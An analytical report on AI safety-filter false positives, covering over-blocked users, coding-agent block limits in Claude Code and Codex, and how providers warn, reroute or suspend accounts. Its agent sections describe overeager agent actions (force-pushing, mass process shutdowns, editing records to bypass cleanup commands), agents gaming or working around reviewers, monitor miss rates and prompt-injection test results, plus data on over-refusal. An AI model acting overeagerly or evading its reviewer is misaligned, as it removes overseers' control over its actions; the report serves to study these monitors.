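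Describing one's own life can trigger a filter. Two of the general-purpose models flagged one of Hu's harmless items, a statement that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. Someone who often discusses their sexuality with a chat assistant could therefore get blocks that other users don't, although one item is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Some of the over-blocking of **biologists and clinicians** was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. It mainly helps people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and it gives healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and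 molecular design still go to the weaker model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", which illustrates the complaint but isn't evidence of how common such blocks were.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured refusals on one professional task, checking biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Some of these refusals may have come from the models rather than from a filter. Either way, a biologist doing the same harmless work could be refused often or not at all, depending on the model.

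**Security researchers** have a problem that false-positive rates can hide. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
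- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, much of which the filters still block.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, where any block is probably a mistake.

For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a block on an authorised penetration test counts as correct, like the block on the honest virologist under OpenAI's policy. A provider could therefore report no false positives even if honest testers had been blocked many times.

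Anthropic also blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless, a practice that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to slip past. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model. In June it added a classifier to stop a newly reported way around the filters, and warned that this would flag more routine coding and debugging. Ordinary programmers' block counts could therefore rise because of an attack that someone else had found.

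Filters also affect people who study AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 had safeguards against some work on developing advanced language models, and that Anthropic agreed to make them visible after criticism. The company apologised and said users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users who cannot tell that a filter intervened have no reason to report a mistake, so complaints are an especially poor guide to how often hidden blocks occur.

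There is much less evidence on **fiction writers**. Xin and colleagues list one blocked creative request, for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party. A crime novelist uses many of the words that trigger filters, so a higher block rate is plausible, but one example is not enough to establish it. Hu's benchmark does not show error rates for **speakers of less common languages**, because it is entirely in English and does not break down errors by dialect or social group. A filter with little training data in Welsh might block harmless Welsh phrases or miss real threats. Providers could find out by having fluent speakers review samples of both blocked and unblocked requests in each language.

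### Two users with 500 requests each

False alarms affect the number of blocks per account more when they fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose two innocent customers each send 500 requests a month. The filter blocks 0.1% of the first customer's requests, which are mostly emails and recipes. The second customer is a security tester, and the filter blocks 3% of her requests. The first account would average 0.5 blocks a month, and the second would average 15.

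The limit from the previous section, the average rate plus three standard deviations, comes to about 6.2 blocks for 500 requests at an average rate of 0.4%, so an account is flagged at seven blocks. If requests are independent, the first customer has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching seven in any given month, while the tester has a chance of more than 99%. The sequential test would also flag her, typically after about 300 requests.

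The average for the whole service doesn't show this, so a provider also needs to know how false blocks are distributed among users. If 990 of 1,000 innocent customers resemble the first and 10 resemble the tester, the overall false-block rate is about 0.13%. The 10 testers receive about 23% of the false blocks but make up nearly all of the innocent accounts that reach seven blocks.

### Correcting the count

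**Severity weights** make a block for ransomware count more than a block for scanning a public website. The example below uses Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories with invented weights and block counts. Anthropic does not say that it scores customers this way. Each user in the example has 15 blocks.

| User | Prohibited (weight 5) | High-risk (weight 1) | Low-risk (weight 0.2) | Benign (weight 0) | Score |
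|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tester | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Ransomware author | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 45.4 |
| Intruder using standard testing methods | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 12.6 |

A limit of 20 points would catch the ransomware author and spare the tester, which a plain count could not do. It would also miss the intruder, whose requests look like the tester's. Only the tester has the system owner's permission, and the filter has no record of that.

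The weights also depend on the filter choosing the right category. Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to see how it works) as benign but debugging malware as prohibited. If the filter mistook two of the tester's benign requests for debugging malware, her score would rise from 12 to 22 and cross the limit.

Weighting by the filter's confidence has a similar weakness. On harmless items, the confidence of one model Hu tested, Llama-3.1-8B, differed from its accuracy by about 73 percentage points on average, so many of its false alarms would receive nearly full weight. Hu then adjusted each model's confidence with a single number, which reduced the overall gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, depending on the model. The same items were still flagged, so this adjustment would make the weights more realistic without removing any false alarms.

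**Separate thresholds by category** can apply in the filter or in the rule that counts its blocks. *PGuard* allows a different threshold for each risk category, with separate settings for prompts and answers and for text and images. A history publisher could then have a more lenient threshold for violence and still have a strict one for chemical weapons.

A change like Anthropic's biology update can help some users much more than others. If a student and a virologist each had 15 biology fallbacks a month, an 85% cut applied equally would leave each with about two. But the update mainly reduced fallbacks on everyday and educational questions, so the student might now have none while the virologist still has nearly 15.

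Separate block limits for each category would stop ten unrelated false alarms from adding up to a suspension, but each extra limit is another chance to flag an innocent account. Suppose there were 29 independent categories, each with its own limit, and an innocent account had a 0.1% chance of crossing any given one. Its chance of crossing at least one would be about 2.9%. The provider would have to raise each limit to compensate, and would then take longer to notice misuse within a single category.

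**Removing duplicate retries** would help the tester if her 15 blocks came from five tasks that she or her agent tried three times each, because counting each task once would put her at five, below the limit. A provider can keep some of the evidence of persistence by merging only identical requests. An agent that resends the same command would then add one block, while somebody testing fifteen phrasings would still add fifteen. This rule would not help an honest user who rewords a question.

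Old logs cannot fully show how well such a rule would work. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows mathematically that once a block changes what an agent tries next, error rates measured on fixed records may not hold in live use. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured has this limitation, because users in a background test never see a block, so they have no reason to retry. A fallback may also produce fewer retries than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. A provider would need to use live accounts to compare counting rules and ways of responding to a block.

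Approved access adds information that the block record lacks. Anthropic has let some users work without the output filters on dangerous weapons topics after checking their organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policies and its information security. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

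Suppose similar approval lowered the tester's block rate from 3% to 0.2%. She would expect one block a month instead of 15, and her chance of reaching seven would fall to about 1 in 12,000. Seven blocks would then be a good reason to look at her account, whereas before approval she would normally have had at least that many. But programmes for institutions are little use to a freelance tester, a student or a novelist, who may have no organisation to vouch for them. The provider could instead use a record of past reviews in which staff found their blocks harmless.

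Approving a user also doesn't establish what they will do later. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes suspicious requests that came through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Individual biology requests can look legitimate, and would look more so coming from someone with a real research post. A provider could keep monitoring approved users and compare each one's block rate with that of others doing similar work, since the general public's rate would no longer be a useful baseline.

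## Block limits in coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that count blocks and interrupt their own work when the count gets too high. These limits apply to one session or task and don't affect the customer's account, so "agent" in this section means the running program. Both companies have published their limits and the error rates of the filters behind them, so readers can estimate how often a limit would interrupt a harmless session.

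### What happens when a filter refuses an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code on a server. The session is in auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes the check in roughly these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, deny it or require a question first.
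2. It approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder without consulting the classifier.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including the force-push, to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and decides.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, usually as the name of a rule such as "Data Exfiltration".

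The agent receives the reason along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It might instead push its work to a new branch, which overwrites nothing, and carry on. The developer can also clear the block, but the message has to specify the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. The permission normally covers only that one action. In auto mode, some blocks, such as those on sending company data outside the company, stay in place whatever the user says.

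Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere on the computer, a second agent reviews the request in place of the user. This reviewer sees the conversation, Codex's earlier actions and their results, and it can look up missing facts. The requests Claude Code sends to its own classifier leave out those results, so the Codex reviewer has more evidence, but also more text that an attacker may have planted. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

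When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. The user can approve one retry of the exact action refused, but the reviewer also examines the retry and may refuse it again.

Both agents therefore normally keep working after a block. Anthropic chose this design because even a low rate of false alarms would ruin long tasks if each one ended the session. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry. The limits apply to agents that the filter blocks repeatedly.

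### Persistence, volume and rate

Claude Code pauses auto mode after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It then goes back to asking the user to approve actions, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action it asked about. Users cannot change either limit. Codex interrupts its work after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. It counts both within a single turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one message.

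The Codex figures date from spring 2026. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) dates OpenAI's documentation page to 11 May. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so the limits may have changed since.

Three blocks in a row are a measure of persistence, because they often come from an agent that keeps pushing at the same obstacle. Twenty blocks in a session are a measure of volume. Claude Code keeps adding to that total for as long as the session lasts and resets it only when the limit itself causes a pause. Ten refusals in 50 reviews are a measure of rate, since older refusals drop out of the window. These invented sessions each reach a different limit, assuming that all the actions belong to one turn:

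| Checked actions | 3 in a row | 20 in total | 10 of the last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, with three successive blocks on one command | Reached | No | No |
| 5,000, with every 250th blocked | No | Reached | No |
| 40, with every fourth blocked | No | No | Reached |

The second session has a block rate of 0.4%, the same as the false-positive rate Anthropic measured for harmless actions, so it may be an ordinary session that ran for a long time. The third has a block rate of 25% and deserves attention much sooner, but it has only half the blocks needed to reach Claude Code's total limit.

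Claude Code counts blocks across turns, so two blocks in each of ten turns would reach its limit of 20. Codex starts a new count with every message, which makes it less likely to interrupt a long conversation over scattered false alarms. But it also has no total that would show correct refusals slowly adding up.

Some blocks that involve no judgement do not count towards these limits. Claude Code does not count a block caused by a separate safety check refusing the classifier's own request. It has another rule for missing verdicts from Anthropic's server, and can stop the turn after ten in a row. Codex also reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Without these distinctions, a provider could mistake an outage for misbehaviour.

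When Anthropic introduced auto mode, reaching a block limit ended an unattended run, because there was no user to ask. In the current version, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a similar setting for interactive sessions, which denies any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission. A few false alarms can no longer end an unattended run, but a compromised agent can now also continue after reaching the limit. Safety in such a run therefore depends more on the classifier recognising each dangerous action.

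### Errors on ordinary work

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' coding sessions. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage greatly reduced false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

Anthropic measured misses on 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to force-push.

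On these figures, an overeager action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one (83% ÷ 0.4%). A block is therefore much stronger evidence here than with the hypothetical filter in the earlier calculations, where the ratio was 12.5. But if only one action in 1,000 were overeager, about 17% of blocked actions would be overeager.

The 0.4% figure may also be out of date. Anthropic measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5, and the list of forbidden actions has grown. Auto mode has become the default for many more customers, whose work may differ from that of Anthropic's staff.

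OpenAI's figures also come from its own employees. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer refused about 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions.

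A recovery does not show that the refusal was correct, because an agent can also work around a false alarm. A separate test by Trębacz and colleagues gives a better indication of how often false alarms occur. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% is an imperfect estimate of the false-positive rate, since users may have approved some requests they should have refused.

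The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions that OpenAI constructed for testing. It also caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. That rate fell to 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the extra misses not serious enough to block. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from actions in real sessions, so these results do not show which product is safer.

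To test Anthropic's classifier against deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic ones into coding sessions. Improvements to the classifier then reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model it tested. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the classifier had very little to prevent. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the share of successful attacks from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

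Anthropic reported in August that about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a refusal at one of its customers, the payroll software company Gusto. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the refusals to learn whether they were useful.

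### How often harmless sessions reach a limit

The same 0.4% can be used to estimate how often Claude Code would interrupt harmless work. The table treats false blocks as independent except in its last column, where a false block has a 30% chance of being followed immediately by another, as might happen when the agent retries a command or needs the same server again. In that column, 0.4% is the chance of a block after an action that passed.

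| Checked harmless actions | Expected blocks if independent | Chance of 20 blocks if independent | Chance of 3 in a row if independent | Chance of 3 in a row with 30% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | Practically zero | 1 in 160,000 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16,000 | 30% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.3% | 1 in 6,300 | 59% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 53% | 1 in 3,100 | 83% |

The limit of 20 blocks rarely interrupts a harmless session of 1,000 actions, but it interrupts about half of harmless sessions of 5,000. At the false-positive rate, 5,000 harmless actions produce 20 blocks on average, so reaching the limit in a session that long is no sign that anything has gone wrong. A harmless agent that runs for days could reach it several times. A limit that grew with the number of checked actions, like those in the funnel chart described earlier, would avoid this problem.

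The chance of three blocks in a row depends almost entirely on how blocks cluster. If 30% of blocks are immediately followed by another, 1,000 actions contain about four separate runs of blocks. Each run has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of reaching three blocks, so the expected number of runs that do is about 0.36, which gives a 30% chance of at least one. That chance would be 4% if only 10% of blocks were followed by another, and 63% if 50% were.

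The calculation assumes a 30% repeat rate and a particular reading of Anthropic's 0.4% figure. If 0.4% is instead the share of harmless actions blocked, including repeats, there are fewer separate runs of blocks, and the chance of interrupting a harmless session of 1,000 actions falls from 30% to about 22%. This second reading is probably closer to what Anthropic measured, since it counted blocks across a collection of actions. Under either reading, clustering makes this limit thousands of times more likely to interrupt a harmless session.

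Some blocks probably occur in clusters. Anthropic tells users that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to the project, so a developer whose company keeps files on a private cloud server might get a block each time the agent tries to use it. Adding that server to the trusted destinations could prevent all of these blocks, while raising the block limit would only delay the interruption.

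Ordinary work is unlikely to reach Codex's limit of 10 refusals in 50 reviews. At the snapshot's refusal rate of about 1%, and if refusals were independent, ten in 50 reviews would practically never happen. A turn with 720 reviews would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of three refusals in a row. Clustering would raise these chances, but a run of three would still be far short of ten.

### Ambiguous requests

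Error rates from ordinary work are a poor guide to tasks where the user has left the boundaries unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 128 such tasks for Claude Code. The agent had to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up old files. The user's aim was clear, but the request could leave unclear which items the agent could act on, how far the effects might reach or how risky the action was.

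The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%) of those that went beyond the user's authorisation. This was partly because 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. For instance, when the usual command for cleaning up files was missing, the agent often edited the underlying records directly.

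Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block on these tasks was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the raw counts as 27 correct blocks and 22 false ones.

The blocks were more closely tied to how dangerous an action looked than to whether it was permitted. Machine Heart reports that the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. That may be sensible when a mistake could do serious damage, but it means someone working on production systems will collect more false blocks than someone doing similar work in a test environment.

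Ji and colleagues do not regard their 81% as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the benchmark with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. Their results, published in November, were similar:

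| Agent | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked | Precision of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 37% |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 33% |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 32% |

The two block rates did not differ significantly for any of the three. Each filter judged its own agent's actions, so the table is not a fair comparison of the products. The verdicts also varied when the researchers resubmitted the same actions. Over three rounds, Claude Code's filter missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions. Two sessions with identical actions can therefore have different block counts by chance.

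Yang and colleagues traced most of the errors to missing instructions. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, so a filter could hardly have enforced that restriction.

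Both agents made fewer errors on the same actions when a sentence added to each request named the permitted environment, owner and part of the software (or, for some branch tasks, the protected branches). Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-positive rate from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and its false-positive rate from 10% to 3%. Some of Codex's remaining errors came from the way it weighs risk against permission. In one run, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them.

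Using a stronger model as the filter did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the filter, Claude Code missed only 1 of the 24 unauthorised actions. But Opus refused to judge any of the requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, an increase that is not evidence about the agent's behaviour.

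At the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured, the limits would often interrupt honest work. If 31.9% of authorised actions were falsely blocked, each independently of the others, ten such actions would have an 18% chance of producing three blocks in a row, and twenty would have a 36% chance. Reaching 20 blocks would take an average of 63 authorised actions. At Codex's 10% rate, fifty authorised actions would have about a 4% chance of producing three blocks in a row and a 2.5% chance of producing ten in total. A user who often gives vague cleanup instructions could therefore reach a limit regularly, while another user with the same filter almost never does.

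### The case for stopping a session

A limit is useful mainly because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get a dangerous action past the filter. If an overeager agent tries one forbidden change in several ways, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 98%. Stopping the session after three blocks in a row lowers that chance to 43%. With the 70% miss rate from the stress test, however, at least one of the first three attempts would pass 97% of the time, so the limit would make little difference.

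These are calculations, and there is little evidence from practice. Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs. The filter flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic credits the filter in all three cases and does not mention a block limit, so the incidents are better evidence for blocking dangerous actions than for counting blocks.

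A mistaken pause usually does little harm if the user is present. Claude Code prompts the user about the action, the user approves it, and auto mode resumes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes these limits as leading to a penalty against the account. Many users would tolerate the interruption even if 30% of long harmless sessions reached a limit, but that error rate would be unacceptable for suspending accounts. Three blocks in a row can be a reasonable threshold for pausing an agent, even though they were not enough to flag an account in the sequential test described earlier.

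A pause does more harm when nobody is available to respond to it. The task may miss its deadline, or the agent may stop after restarting only half of a group of servers, leaving them on different software versions. Resuming the session does not undo these effects or anything else the agent did before the pause. Stopping between self-contained steps would be safer where possible, but an agent that seems to be destroying data should stop at once.

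The value of handing over to a person also depends on that person's attention. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Users might examine the prompt that follows a tripped limit more closely than a routine one because it is unusual, but a user who has just seen several false alarms may be inclined to approve it.

### What a tripped limit leaves unexplained

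Reaching a block limit is as ambiguous as a single block, because an overeager agent, an attacker's instructions or a mistaken filter can each cause it. OpenAI stops Codex after repeated refusals partly to discourage it from gaming its reviewer. Anthropic introduced its limits to protect against a compromised or overeager agent, but its current documentation says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. If the user has not described those systems, Claude Code offers to help write the description after several blocks.

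A tripped limit calls for tighter restrictions if the agent was trying to get round its reviewer, but broader permissions if the user was misunderstood. Neither company's published figures show how many tripped limits had each cause. Recording tripped limits as misconduct on an account would penalise some customers for an incomplete configuration.

The blocked actions give some indication of why the blocks occurred. Claude Code lists recent denials and the rule behind each, and the user can inspect the full command. Three blocks on uploads to the company's own server suggest that the server is missing from the list of trusted destinations, while three blocked attempts to read different people's passwords would be much more worrying.

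Another way to find the cause of the blocks is to state the permissions clearly and run the task again. Yang and colleagues did this with all 128 tasks on each of three agents, and none proposed an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. If the blocks stop after the permissions are clarified, vague instructions probably caused them. If they continue, somebody should examine what the agent had read and what it was trying to do. However, the researchers took their wording from the answer key, so it was complete and correct, whereas real users may forget a restriction. The experiment also did not include attackers who adapt to the filter's responses.

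## How AI services warn, restrict and suspend accounts

A user can usually get Claude Code working again with one approval after it reaches a block limit, but a customer may lose access for days or permanently when a provider acts against their account. Providers publish the stages that lead to such a sanction, but rarely the number of blocks needed to reach each stage.

The rules below apply to accounts, including those of whole organisations, and not to running agents. OpenAI distinguishes between the two in its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, which explains that a flag on an agent's actions does not establish that the user violated a policy. OpenAI's account rules, however, treat repeated flags as possible evidence against the customer.

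### OpenAI's warnings and cut-offs

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced rules, mainly about dangerous biology and chemistry, for organisations that build products on its models through its API, or programming interface. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If these requests continue past a stated deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

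Suppose one of a tutoring company's 10,000 students keeps asking how to grow a dangerous virus. After the warning, the company has about a week to find that student. This is much easier if the company already attaches a user code, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier, to each request. OpenAI can then trace the requests to one student and, if it is highly confident of a violation, block that identifier without affecting the other students.

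Mistakenly blocking the student would be hard to correct because OpenAI cannot currently lift such a block. The company could issue a new code, but OpenAI asks customers to prevent blocked users from returning through new accounts. Identifiers also depend on the company's own login system. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session ID instead, and a blocked visitor could probably get a new one by starting another session.

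OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different procedure for suspected hacking. When suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models. If the customer sends identifiers for its end users, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. If the customer doesn't send them, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI mentions the review and warnings only for individual end users, so a company that doesn't send identifiers may get less protection from a sanction that affects many more people. The restriction lasts seven days, but a customer can ask support to end it sooner.

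OpenAI uses strikes to track each account's risk over time in its coding products, and these strikes can lead to expert review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company considers the potential harm, the user's apparent intent and whether the requests are escalating. It may then warn the user, restrict access to the strongest cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Expert review matters because the monitor behind the strikes often errs on difficult cases. On a deliberately hard test set, only 37.1% of the user prompts it flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

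### Slower answers and weaker models

OpenAI can also slow an account's responses without cutting off its access. Developers can choose to stream answers from the API, receiving each piece as the model writes it. If a user may be violating policy, OpenAI can hold a streamed answer back while it runs further checks, then release all of it or none. This prevents a hostile user from collecting the first part of an answer before a filter stops it. Because an honest user only has to wait a short time, a delay is reasonable even when the evidence against an account is weak.

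With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made such checks depend on an account's recent history. A high volume of potentially risky cybersecurity or biology requests can temporarily trigger extra checks on every request to the Sol and Terra models, so a security tester might also have to wait for help with an invoice. New risky activity extends the period, and someone whose daily work triggers flags may seldom be free of the extra checks. OpenAI tells users that the notice about these checks does not by itself mean they broke the rules. It may also offer to retry the request with a faster but less capable model.

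If the check blocks a permitted request, OpenAI advises the user to try again with a narrower scope and less detail. A rule that counted every rewording as evidence of bad intent would penalise users for following this advice.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI sent suspected cybersecurity requests to a weaker model without offering users a choice. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), flagged requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. Vaughan cites dozens of false flags reported on Codex's public issue tracker. Four months later, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed harmless tasks that had triggered warnings, such as reviewing how a program stores its passwords or assessing a known flaw in a software component. These reports show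 that false flags happened, but not how often.

Rerouting does less harm than suspension because the customer can keep working, but it can mislead a customer who does not notice it. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post, a paying user says Codex suddenly became slower and felt different in February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Someone who had not checked might have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex or accepted worse code, and would have had no reason to appeal. By April, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request.

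OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the filters may affect security professionals' work while the company adjusts them. OpenAI offers these professionals identity verification as a remedy, but warns approved users that it may still block, slow or reroute their requests. After correcting a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual users affected. It apologised and asked them to verify again and reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

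### Microsoft's four stages

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own abuse monitoring there. Microsoft describes four stages:

1. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and answers and rate its severity.
2. A second system scores the customer's pattern of use. It considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether behaviour such as repeated attempts to defeat the model's safety rules suggests intent.
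3. A reviewer checks the finding. By default this is another AI model, but Microsoft employees may step in when the automated review is not confident enough or is unavailable.
4. If the review confirms that abuse has passed a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who do not act, and those responsible for severe or recurring abuse.

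The second stage's scoring resembles the severity weights described earlier, with signs of intent added. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to be exempt from human review, but Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse may then be less accurate. A hospital that is exempted to protect its patients' privacy might therefore face a higher risk that nobody corrects a classifier's mistake.

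Customers do not always get the explanation that the fourth stage implies. In *OpenAI Access Blocked*, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 3 September 2025, Nell (2025) reported that Azure had temporarily blocked his company's access while the company was testing prompts. The block came with an error message about behaviour that might violate the content policy, and Nell asked what had caused the block and how to get it lifted. On 22 September, a support moderator confirmed that Microsoft had unblocked the account and improved its content filtering, but did not say what had caused the block.

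Microsoft leaves its customers to deal with their own end users. Its dashboard gives each potentially abusive user an abuse score between 0 and 1, and shows how the score has changed, along with the counts and ratios mentioned earlier. Microsoft describes the score as a normalised measure of risk rather than the probability that the user is abusive. The dashboard can score users only if the customer sends a code for each one.

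### Automatic blocks and automatic alerts

Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which companies use to build medical chat assistants, automatically blocks an end user who sends several problematic prompts in a short period. If the user has not logged in, the service can block only the conversation. Microsoft doesn't define "several" or "short". The company that built the assistant can see the prompts and unblock the user.

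The service requires filters for sexual content and self-harm, among other subjects, and patients have good reasons to discuss both. Microsoft's added check for legitimate healthcare questions should help, but a distressed patient who repeats a blocked question could still lose access at a bad moment. The customer can reverse the block, so a mistake should be easier to correct than one involving an OpenAI identifier, as long as someone at the clinic checks the list.

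A company can also use a block count only to alert its staff. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, a published rule for companies that run AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, raises an alert when one user has more than one violation on the same model within 60 minutes. If a filter falsely blocked 0.4% of requests at random, an innocent user who sent 100 requests in an hour would have about a 6% chance of triggering the alert. A single false block followed by a blocked retry would also trigger it.

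Two blocks is much too low a threshold for suspending people, but it is more reasonable for deciding whose activity to look at. Elastic tells analysts to read the user's recent prompts, check for other alerts in the past 48 hours, and find out whether the person was testing a new model or policy. It also lists disabling or limiting the account as a possible response during an investigation, but a company that did this after every alert would be suspending people for two blocks.

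### Anthropic, Google and Amazon

Anthropic, Google and Amazon describe their procedures in less detail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the rules for Bedrock. The other rows in the table summarise Anthropic help pages, Google's Gemini API page, and other Google and Google Cloud pages on consumer products and business customers.

| Service | Possible steps before suspension | What the customer may lose | Route back |
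|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Warning | The account, or access through an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold | Appeal form or request for review |
| Gemini API | Email, then limits on use | The API and, for serious violations, other Google services | Appeal link |
| Google's consumer AI products | Notice of a confirmed violation | AI features or use of the Google account | Appeal link |
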